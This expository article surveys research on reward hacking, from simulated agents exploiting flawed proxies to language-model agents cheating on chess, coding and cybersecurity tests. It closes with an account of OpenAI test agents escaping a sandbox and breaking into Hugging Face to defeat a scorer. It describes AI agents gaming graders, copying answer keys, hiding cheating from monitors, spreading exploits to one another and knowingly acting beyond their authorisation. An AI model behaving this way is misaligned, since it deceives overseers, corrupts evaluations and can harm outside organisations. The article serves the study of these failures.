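An agent can also exploit errors in a simulator that is itself a neural network. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) trained a network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting fireballs and could put out fireballs that had begun to form. Moving this way has no such effect in the real game, and Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such a policy looks good in the learned model but fails in the actual environment.

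### Larger agents and sudden changes

In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested what happens as agents improve, which anecdotes like these don't show. They used simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin treatment for diabetes, along with an Atari game. For each task they wrote flawed proxy rewards to train the agents and a true reward used only to judge them.

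Their proxies had three kinds of flaw. In traffic, for example, a proxy might count the right things but give one of them, such as hard braking, too little weight. It might substitute a related quantity for the one that matters, such as speed for journey time. Or it might measure the right quantity too narrowly, such as only on the road near a junction.

The team then varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the neural network, the length of training and two features of the interface: how finely the agent could choose its actions and how noisy its observations were. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones.

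In some cases the change was abrupt, which Pan and colleagues called a phase transition. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway, and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, but those with networks above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road and kept it there.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how stopping can raise the average speed, which the agent is rewarded for. Suppose 20 cars, including the agent's, travel at 20 metres per second when the agent merges. If it stops instead, the other 19 don't have to slow down, so they travel at 25. The average rises from 20 to 23.75, even though one car never arrives. The true reward depended on journey time, so it fell sharply.

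Someone who tested only the smaller networks would have seen cars merge properly and had no reason to expect a larger network to stop the car instead. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed a detection task, in which a monitor must identify policies that behave abnormally, and tested several simple detectors. Hacking occurred in only five of their nine settings, so their results don't suggest that it is inevitable with a flawed reward.

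Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) later used the same simulations to refine the idea of a proxy. In *Correlated Proxies*, they point out that people pick a proxy because it works for behaviour they have already seen. They start from a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving, and call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that this policy produces. Under ordinary driving, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the correlation broke down after training in the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations, and for a language model trained on human feedback.

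This definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, under which almost any imperfect reward is hackable. It counts a proxy as hackable only if the proxy seemed reasonable beforehand and then did harm. It also explains how a sensible designer could choose average speed as the proxy, since ordinary drivers don't park on a slip road to help traffic.

The link between capability and hacking now looks less simple than it did in 2022. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger models trained on images and text hacked less, though the largest, with 32 billion parameters, still had a hacking rate of 11.9% under the most favourable conditions. *SpecBench* (2026) found a similar decline among coding agents, also without reaching zero, whereas *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that hacking in one coding environment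 appeared only above a certain model size. Size is not the only influence, since in *Countdown-Code* (2026) one model with 8 billion parameters never learned an exploit that all the others of about its size learned, even after earlier training on examples that contained it.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the traffic simulation, the agent could raise the proxy most by doing something the designers didn't want, so extra capability could only help it find that behavior. In many language-model tasks, an honest solution also earns full reward, and a more capable model is better at producing one.

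*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) offers some direct evidence that hacking depends on how much reward the honest route offers compared with the exploit. Its models solved problems honestly for a period, then often returned to hacking. Limiting how many correct answers could count towards each training update shortened the honest period and brought hacking back sooner. With easier problems, one of the two models never went back to hacking.

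*SimHack* (2026) makes progress on the lack of warning by using a lightweight simulation to predict, before the real training starts, when detectable hacking will begin. The predictions carried over to changes in model size, learning rate and the order of the training problems. The simulation also aims to predict which training set-ups carry more risk, but it doesn't reproduce training in every detail.

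### Gridworlds with a hidden score

The simulations by Pan and colleagues have become a common benchmark. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses them and a much simpler game about watering tomatoes. That game comes from the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments that Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017.

In each of the nine gridworlds, an agent moves around a grid of squares and trains on a visible reward, R. A hidden performance score, R*, measures how well the agent did what the designers wanted. In some of the gridworlds the two scores differ, and a gap between them suggests that the agent is gaming the reward. In the others they are identical, and the agent faces a different problem, such as a layout that changes after training.

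Boat Race is a small version of CoastRunners. The agent earns visible reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden score depends on its progress around the track. In Absent Supervisor, a short path to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. Crossing it always lowers the hidden score, but it lowers the visible reward only when a supervisor is present. In the tomato game, the visible reward depends on how the plants look, and the agent can go to a square from which they all look watered.

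In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the gridworlds into text so that language models could play them. They first tested four existing models without further training. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares, even after noting in its reasoning that it had been doing so. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and came close to the maximum hidden score.

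The prompts gave the models a map, their own symbol and a list of moves, but did not state a goal or describe the reward. A low hidden score in this test could therefore come from misunderstanding the task. When the researchers told another model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from -9 to 22. Misunderstanding could also produce a good score. In an environment that tests whether agents resist being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well because it mistook the interruption tile for something to collect and walked into it.

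The training experiments are better evidence because there the reward did shape the behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model made four attempts from the same starting point, and the algorithm reinforced those that earned more than the rest. In Boat Race, models of every size ended up moving back and forth over one arrow tile. For the two larger models, the visible reward settled at about 22 and the hidden score near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps.

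Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a lack of exploration. The models could read the map well enough to find the nearest source of reward at once, and training reinforced that strategy before they had tried a lap. As in the earlier policy-gradient example, an easy action crowds out a rare one. If one attempt in 1,000 completes a lap, more than 99% of groups of four attempts contain no lap. A method that assigned credit to individual steps didn't help. In Absent Supervisor, a prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the same result.

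The reported figures suggest that exploration is only part of the explanation. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a visible reward of about 24 by completing laps, barely more than the 22 that the trained models earned by going back and forth. Even if those models had tried a lap, the visible reward would have given them little reason to prefer it. In Absent Supervisor, the short path earns more when the supervisor is absent. More exploration could teach a model to take the safe path under supervision, but not at other times.

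Training also did not worsen the hidden scores overall. In Boat Race, they were between -23 and -29 before training, so a final score near 0 is an improvement. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model's hidden score rose from -62.5 to about 25, while its visible reward rose to about 40. The models became more competent at the task, but the visible reward improved more than the hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao stopped the largest model's runs in these two environments early because of their cost, so its final behaviour is unknown.

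Two of the environments in which both scores are the same produced opposite results. In one, where the layout changes after training, models of all sizes learned the task well. In the other, the agent has to cross an island without stepping into water, and it loses a point for each step. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, because ending the attempt early scored better than wandering around without finding the goal. In one run, the largest model learned to reach the goal reliably. The reward was correct, but the smaller models settled on a poor strategy because they found it first.

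### What the catalogues can show

Much of the evidence about specification gaming comes from collections of examples. Besides the list by Krakovna and colleagues, the best known is a 2018 collection by Joel Lehman and colleagues. It covers artificial life and evolutionary computation, in which programs improve through repeated variation and selection. Researchers in those fields had mostly shared such stories informally. Dharna and colleagues wrote a sequel to the 2018 collection with 26 accounts, 16 of which are new and come directly from the scientists involved.

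The catalogues are good evidence that agents exploit many different things, including scoring rules, physics engines, opponents and human judges. In one case, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, which made the person watching think the hand had grasped it.

Different learning methods can arrive at similar exploits. Lehman's collection includes a six-legged robot that turned upside down to move without its feet touching the ground. Years later, researchers used another method to look for new ways for a simulated humanoid to walk. When they removed the rule that ended an attempt after a fall, the humanoid dropped to the ground at once and slid along on its hips with its feet almost entirely in the air. When unrelated algorithms find the same kind of loophole, the cause is more likely to be the task than a quirk of one algorithm.

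Dharna and colleagues go further and write that such mischief is "the rule and not the exception". Their collection can't support that claim because, like Krakovna's list, it includes only surprising cases, which makes exploits look more common than they are. It also leaves out exploits that nobody noticed, which makes them look less common. The catalogues overlap too, so adding up their entries would count some cases twice. The CoastRunners boat appears in both Krakovna's and Dharna's, and Lehman and Krakovna co-wrote the latest collection.

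Controlled experiments at least include the cases in which nothing went wrong, such as four of the nine settings that Pan and colleagues tested. But Pan and colleagues deliberately chose flawed rewards, so the failure rate of five in nine could be very different for rewards that developers believe to be sound.

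## Tests of language-model agents

Developers now train language models on large numbers of tasks that a computer can check. Much like the simulated agents, the models can either solve the task or find another way to satisfy the check. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers build a typical coding task. They copy a public software project as it stood just before somebody fixed a bug. The model receives the copy and a description of the bug, and it earns reward if its changes pass hidden tests that fail without a fix. Developers can run so many of these tasks because nobody has to read the code.

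A model can pass the tests and earn the same reward as it would for an honest fix without working one out. It might tamper with the tests, write code that recognises their inputs, or find the fix that the project's programmers later wrote, which sometimes survives in the stored history of the model's copy of the project.

The harder the task, the more likely training is to reinforce a shortcut. As a hypothetical example, a model works honestly in 90% of its attempts and searches for a leaked answer in the other 10%, and the search succeeds 60% of the time. If honest work solves an easy task 90% of the time, searches account for about 7% of the rewarded attempts. If honest work solves a hard task only 5% of the time, they account for about 57%. Developers still have a reason to train on hard tasks, because a model learns little from a task it always solves.

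Researchers usually test finished models, which may keep habits they learned in training even though the test offers no reward. Outsiders rarely know what that training contained.

### Told to win a board game

A 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, comes closest to giving models the objective of winning. They told language models to beat a strong chess engine, and some of the models altered the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) lists OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 among these models. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

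Malmqvist ran a similar test with tic-tac-toe in *Winning at All Cost* (2025), in which the models could edit the software that ran the game. They most often changed the saved position by removing the opponent's pieces, giving themselves an extra turn or setting up a board one move from victory. Less often, they tried to rewrite the rules for winning. Some, especially OpenAI's o3-mini, tried to weaken the opponent.

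The wording of the goal affected which shortcut the models took. When told not to lose, they often quit the game, which literally satisfies the instruction. The opponent seems to have used a perfect-play program. If so, a model told to win could not do so honestly, because perfect play at tic-tac-toe can't be beaten.

One objection to the chess tests is that if a model can't beat a top chess engine by playing, an instruction to win may suggest that other means are allowed. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this objection in *CheatBench*, using a chess evaluation that Dean Valentine of Goodhart Labs had published that year. The model could reach a chess engine from inside the test, and Valentine counted consulting it during the game as cheating. The original prompt said the aim was to measure the model's ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". Phan and colleagues changed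 that one sentence to say the aim was to measure its chess ability "with other players".

GPT-6 Astra consulted the engine in 18 of 20 games with the original prompt and in 3 of 20 with the new one. Claude Fable 5.1 went from 6 of 20 to none. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as Fable's about 2% of the time. Much of the cheating therefore depended on a sentence in the original prompt that gave the models an impossible task.

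The objection explains only part of the behavior, though. Both prompts also described the test as one of the model's own ability to play chess, which an engine's moves can't demonstrate, and Astra still used the engine in three games after the change. Altering the position is also harder to excuse than asking an engine for advice. A person might reasonably wonder whether an engine is allowed, but few people would take "win" as permission to remove the other side's pieces.

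Phan and colleagues also wrote their own board-game tests, in which the agent starts chess or Go from a favourable position against another model. An honest win looks possible here, and cheating again means consulting an engine. Cheating rates among the nine agents they compared ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to 100% for Grok 4.7. Astra cheated in 25% of its games. All nine agents had the same goal, so whether an agent cheated depended heavily on the model and the software around it.

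### What reinforcement learning adds

Thaman tested 13 models on tasks that could be solved honestly and resembled ordinary technical work, such as cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up a program and rebuilding damaged records. The prompts did not mention cheating or monitoring. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to pick out certain entries from a large log. It came across the grading system's list of answers and copied it, which took two steps instead of about eight. The output was correct, so o3 would have received full marks if only the output had been graded.

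The share of runs with at least one exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero (95% confidence interval 10.0% to 18.5%). The rate for DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model, was only 0.6% (0.1% to 2.6%). R1-Zero's rate was at least 11 percentage points higher than V3's in each of the four kinds of task.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good responses, and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The comparison therefore can't show whether reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to exploit tasks or the examples taught V3 not to, which is why Thaman calls it observational. Greater general ability is a less likely explanation, because the models completed similar shares of the tasks, 78% for V3 and 81% for R1-Zero.

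Thaman also compares models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and for each company the model that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning had the higher rate. This is weaker evidence, because the difference between Anthropic's models could reflect improvements the company made between versions. Its higher rate, 3.9%, belongs to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is older than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

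*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compares four pairs of models. In each pair, the second model is the first with more training in reasoning. In one of the tests that didn't involve coding, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer-service agent could leave out the link to a rating form when a customer was angry. The rate of specification gaming was 32% to 170% higher in the second model of every pair. The average increase was 301% in the coding tests and 43% in the others, which fits the fact that much of this training uses coding problems.

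One of these pairs was DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and R1's rate was 56% higher than V3's. In Thaman's test, R1-Zero's rate was about 23 times V3's. The two comparisons used different tests and different reasoning models, so the size of the effect remains very uncertain, even for models built on the same base.

Even a before-and-after comparison leaves the cause of the increase unclear. The earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to reach the exploit, so part of the increase may come from the later models' greater skill. Outsiders also can't inspect the training runs, so they can't tell whether the models had earned reward for similar exploits or had learned a general style of reasoning that makes exploits easier to notice.

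In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model in environments with known loopholes. Phan and colleagues report that such training produced agents that attacked other organisations' systems in simulated tests to obtain higher rewards. Because the researchers chose what to reward, the experiment is better evidence about cause than a comparison of finished models. However, it is evidence only about what this kind of training can do, and developers normally try to remove loopholes they know about.

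Thaman found that task difficulty also affects how often models use exploits after training. He made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and extra checks, but left the available exploits unchanged. The median honest solution grew from 12 steps to 23, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.8%, a change too small to be reliable on its own.

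Rates also rose sharply when Thaman chained five steps of a task together. An agent could check its own results in the first four steps, but the grader judged the fifth against data the agent couldn't see. Thaman suggests that agents turn to shortcuts when they can no longer tell whether honest work has succeeded, though longer chains also give them more opportunities to cheat.

### How often current agents cheat

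Most of CheatBench's ten task categories share the same design. The prompt makes clear that the agent should do its own work, for example because an interviewer wants to assess its writing. The researchers also plant a clue that leads to an answer or to another candidate's submission. An agent may find the clue and look around without penalty, but it cheats if it tries to open or use what the clue leads to. One category, sycophancy, instead measures how far the model's estimates shift towards the user's opinion.

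The table gives each agent's overall score and its rates in three of the categories.

| Agent | Overall | Board games | Mathematics | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% | 62% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 50% | 82% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 2% | 92% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 25% | 90% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 34% | 75% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 82% | 95% | 0% |
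| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 0% | 52% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 93% | 98% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 100% | 98% | 15% |

An agent's cheating rate in one category is a poor guide to its rate in another. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at board games but cheated in 68% of the software tasks, while GPT-6 Sol did almost the reverse. Even Claude Opus 5.5, which had the lowest overall cheating score, usually opened a planted proof when the researchers asked it to solve an open problem in mathematics.

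These rates are high partly because honest work often can't succeed. In one test, agents count the pieces of a jigsaw by eye, but the checker rejects the true count and accepts only a planted number. In another, agents design a protein, and the checker accepts only sequences that the researchers planted. Phan and colleagues wanted success to look possible, so that agents would not treat the task as broken and try to repair it. The rates therefore measure what agents do after honest attempts keep failing, and are weaker evidence of how agents behave when tasks go well.

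In one protein task, after seven of its designs were rejected, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission because doing so would misrepresent its own ability. It opened the file in its next action. Suspecting a trap didn't seem to deter agents either. They cheated in 75% of the runs in which they said that the test might be about their honesty, and in 62% of the other runs. These figures don't show that suspicion caused cheating, because an agent that looks for a shortcut is also more likely to notice that someone planted it.

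The harness also affected the results. When Phan and colleagues moved Muse Spark 1.3 from its developer's own harness to a general one, its average rate outside sycophancy rose from 42% to 97%, while Astra's hardly changed. A reminder to work independently cut Astra's overall score to about 4%, so the rates also depend on how explicit the prompt is.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found much lower rates of cheating in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026). The tasks are cybersecurity exercises in which a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. Because the tasks require hacking, AISI counts an action as cheating only if it falls outside the task's scope or breaks the rules. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking a system that was not the target and probing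 the evaluation software for the answer.

All five models that AISI tested tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from AISI's chart, ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI used another language model to detect cheating and treats the figures as lower bounds because this monitor may have missed some cases. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most likely to search the internet for solutions, and The Decoder connects this behavior with the July 2026 intrusion into the company Hugging Face.

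In AISI's most serious case, its staff had misconfigured the task, which made it impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. As in the chess tests, the model had no honest way to succeed, but here the task was impossible by accident, and agents doing real work will sometimes face such tasks too.

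Gui tested whether models would try to cheat even when there was no answer to find. He gave nine models 20 difficult bug fixes and other changes from three large software projects, with three runs for each task. He had removed later versions of the code and cut off the internet, but nearly every model still searched for the answer. Some looked for later versions in the project's history, some tried to recover deleted data, and others searched the rest of the computer for another copy of the code. They usually made an honest attempt first and started searching when it stalled.

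Gui deliberately doesn't rank the models, but their results differed widely. MiniMax M3.1 Flash made at least one search of these kinds in nine of the last ten tasks. Kimi K2.7 did so in only one, a build problem, and Gui thinks that search was ordinary engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 had the same single entry across all 20 tasks. Gui tested no GPT models, because his harness did not support them.

Some of these searches were arguably not cheating. Looking through installed software is normal for a programmer, and the prompts he describes did not forbid it. What some models wrote as they searched is better evidence of cheating. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark, that such benchmarks often start from a complete copy of a project, and that the fix might still be in that copy.

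Gui believes that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. That would explain why the searches are so specialised and why they continue when there is no answer to find. But he did not compare models with different training, and a model could also have learned it from public discussions of benchmarks, where people have described this exploit in detail.

The rates from these studies can't be averaged or ranked. Phan and colleagues planted a tempting route in most of their tasks and often ensured that honest work would fail, whereas Thaman and AISI mostly recorded what agents did with the opportunities in ordinary test systems. AISI stated in its rules what was out of scope, while CheatBench leaves the agent to infer it. Gui recorded whether a kind of search appeared in any of three runs, which makes it look more common than counting single runs would.

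The studies give mixed evidence on whether more capable agents cheat more. AISI found no clear trend across its five models and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. In tests by Phan and colleagues, two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the planted clues than newer agents did and acted on fewer of those they found. Yet Claude Opus 5.5 scored far lower than Claude Opus 5, which averaged 49% across the nine categories other than sycophancy. Developers can therefore change how often an agent takes shortcuts, even though ability helps it find them.

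### When one agent sees another cheat

Agents increasingly work in groups and read one another's work, so a shortcut one agent discovers may become easy for all of them to find. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, each with its design and main analysis fixed in advance. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to write code that singled out test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

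Agents that worked alone broke the rule 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which listed each member's code and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the record was still empty. In a further experiment, Vaid traced most of this cheating to one sentence in the team instructions explaining that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Adding that sentence to single agents' instructions led 30 of 68 to cheat, and after Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 agents did.

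Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One accepted cheat was usually enough, and for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, it raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

A teammate's cheat could have this effect in two ways. It shows a method that works, which makes the shortcut easier to find, and the label shows that the system will accept it, which lowers the penalty an agent might expect. Vaid tried to separate the two by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. When he told agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Acceptance clearly mattered, but 54 of 84 agents still copied the cheat when he removed both the labels and the sentence about acceptance.

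An AI reviewer did not stop agents from copying cheats either. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too, although a rejection nearly always appeared beside it. Agents that can read a rejected solution can still learn from it how to pass the test.

Warnings from honest agents helped more when they came early. After a teammate warned them about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record already showed it as accepted.

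Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

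Results for new problems were mixed in the smaller experiments as well. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared (39% against 32%). The released models did not change during these experiments, so the effect must have come from the text each agent could read.

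Claude Opus 5.5, again an exception, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so the spread isn't inevitable. The evidence is also narrower than the total of 20,111 agents suggests. That total counts separate model sessions, about 80% of them with GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so it is unclear how often one would appear in a working team.

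### What cheating does to test scores

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported that models in its 2025 tests had found leaked solutions and copied the grader's answers. Thaman cites its reports on o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat METR's cases as examples that arose under particular tasks and harnesses, and caution against reading them as estimates of how common the behaviour is.

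A year later, cheating made one of METR's main measurements very hard to interpret. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. The estimate depends on where the success rate falls to 50%, so scoring a few long tasks differently can change it greatly.

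Thaman's results show that the same problem can distort comparisons between models. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and o3 completed 87.9%, so they look about equal, but o3 used an exploit in 11.8% of its runs and Opus in none. If all of those runs counted among o3's successes, it completed only about 76% of the tasks without an exploit. Gui cites a similar finding from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Most of one leading model's successes on a coding benchmark came from recovering an existing fix, and its score fell substantially when Cursor blocked access to the project's history and the web.

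Gui reports that Hao Wang and colleagues audited agent benchmarks in 2026 with a system called BenchJack and found exploitable flaws in nearly all of them. Because such an audit deliberately looks for weaknesses, it can find flaws that a model would never come across in ordinary use. It helps show how far to trust a benchmark, but only records of what models did can show how often they exploit its flaws.

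Checking those records takes a lot of work. AISI reviews them by hand before it publishes a capability result, and believes that no undetected cheating has affected its published scores. Asking the models whether they cheated is not a reliable alternative, because they did not consistently admit it and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

A model's written reasoning helps somewhat more, but it is often missing or contains no mention of the cheating. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of the actions that AISI classed as cheating, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of such actions in 40% of cases. In Thaman's tests, 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit justification. These justifications usually presented the exploit as an efficient way to finish the job, so a reviewer who searched only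 for admissions of cheating could miss many exploits.

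## Incidents on real systems and reports from users

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and the break-in resulted from their attempts to cheat on it.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One was OpenAI's technical report on its own investigation. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

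### From a test to a real company

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known vulnerability and asks it to use that vulnerability to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a "flag". Agents were told to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. It also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work, to measure the models' full ability.

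Some of the tasks are impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into with the intended vulnerability. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. OpenAI's figure may be lower because its scorer checked only the flag, so an agent could pass an impossible task by getting the flag some other way.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used this service to leave a request for help. Other agents found the request and replied. About 1,200 agents eventually used the resulting message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

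Agents also found a way to reach the internet. On 10 July, one of them discovered login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and between 11 and 13 July agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. About 700 agents took part. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

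Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. When it announced the intrusion on 16 July, Hugging Face knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model powered them. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 20 July, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test.

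Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Agents had been leaving each other notes in a shared service since May. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced a security alert to an earlier ExploitGym run, but the response team advised that the run did not have to stop.

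### Answers or the scorer

Accounts of what the agents wanted from Hugging Face differ. Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching the company's datasets for answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report gives much the same explanation, that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

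Wijk and colleagues base this partly on the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Agents could have more than one motive, and 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When each agent was assigned one main motive, about 60% were after the scorer and about 30% were after solutions or records.

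The two accounts overlap because most agents expressed both motives. The categories are also hard to separate, because a record of somebody else's attempt might contain a solution as well as clues about how the scorer judged that attempt.

The scorer explanation fits the tasks better. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. Many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution. With no answer to steal, they needed a way to make the scorer accept something else.

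The counts are rough. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol classified the motives, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the results closely. Sol was one of the models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They had six days at OpenAI to work with about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and they could not run the research model themselves.

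### Days of work to beat a missing check

Whichever motive mattered more, the agents already had an easier route than the intrusion. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title as the full report, writes that they developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. They had worked out how the test generated its flags and could calculate the right one for any task.

Submitting that flag would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they believed that a second check of their transcripts would reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not included such a check. Much of what the agents did over the following days, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past the check they expected.

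Of the three senses of "cheapest", the lowest expected penalty fits best, if it means the penalty the agents expected rather than the real one. If an agent thinks that submitting the calculated flag has a 5% chance of passing, and that a long project to deceive the scorer would raise this to 10%, and only the final score matters, then the project is worth doing however many steps it takes, as long as the budget lasts. These agents had large budgets. OpenAI found that agents could be more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and when they were allowed more reasoning.

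This argument can explain too much, because almost any behaviour fits it if we suppose the agent expected little downside. Cases where agents compared their options in writing are more informative. One agent, about to submit its work, considered an experiment that would interfere with the scoring. It estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and had perhaps a 20% chance of ruining the agent's own result, so it dropped the idea. An agent that cared only about its own score should make the same choice.

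Other agents instead risked their own tasks to get information for the group. Some thought they had little to lose because they had already seen the calculated flag and expected the imagined check to disqualify them for it. One of these agents still had a very large budget and hesitated to end its run early, but other agents on the board urged it to go ahead, and it reasoned that its chances might already be close to zero.

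That does not account for all the cooperation. Agents usually shared their discoveries with no clear benefit to their own task, and explicit trades were rare. OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, which may explain this better than the reward for any single task. The sharing also resembles how cheating spread through shared records in Vaid's experiments, except that here the agents built the record themselves.

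Many agents had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them, but hoped to find something useful and pass it on. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the agents had discovered, by 13 July, a general way to fool the scorer.

The incident is therefore some evidence that agents will attempt a long, forbidden route when honest work can't succeed and the simple cheat looks likely to fail, but it is little evidence that they minimise effort.

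### Did the models know their limits?

An agent that misunderstands what it is allowed to do is making a mistake, which is different from taking a shortcut. Fortune suggested in late July that OpenAI's models may not have considered their work cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

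A month later, Wijk and colleagues published the agents' reasoning, which suggests that the agents knew the attack was not authorised. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue, noting that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part.

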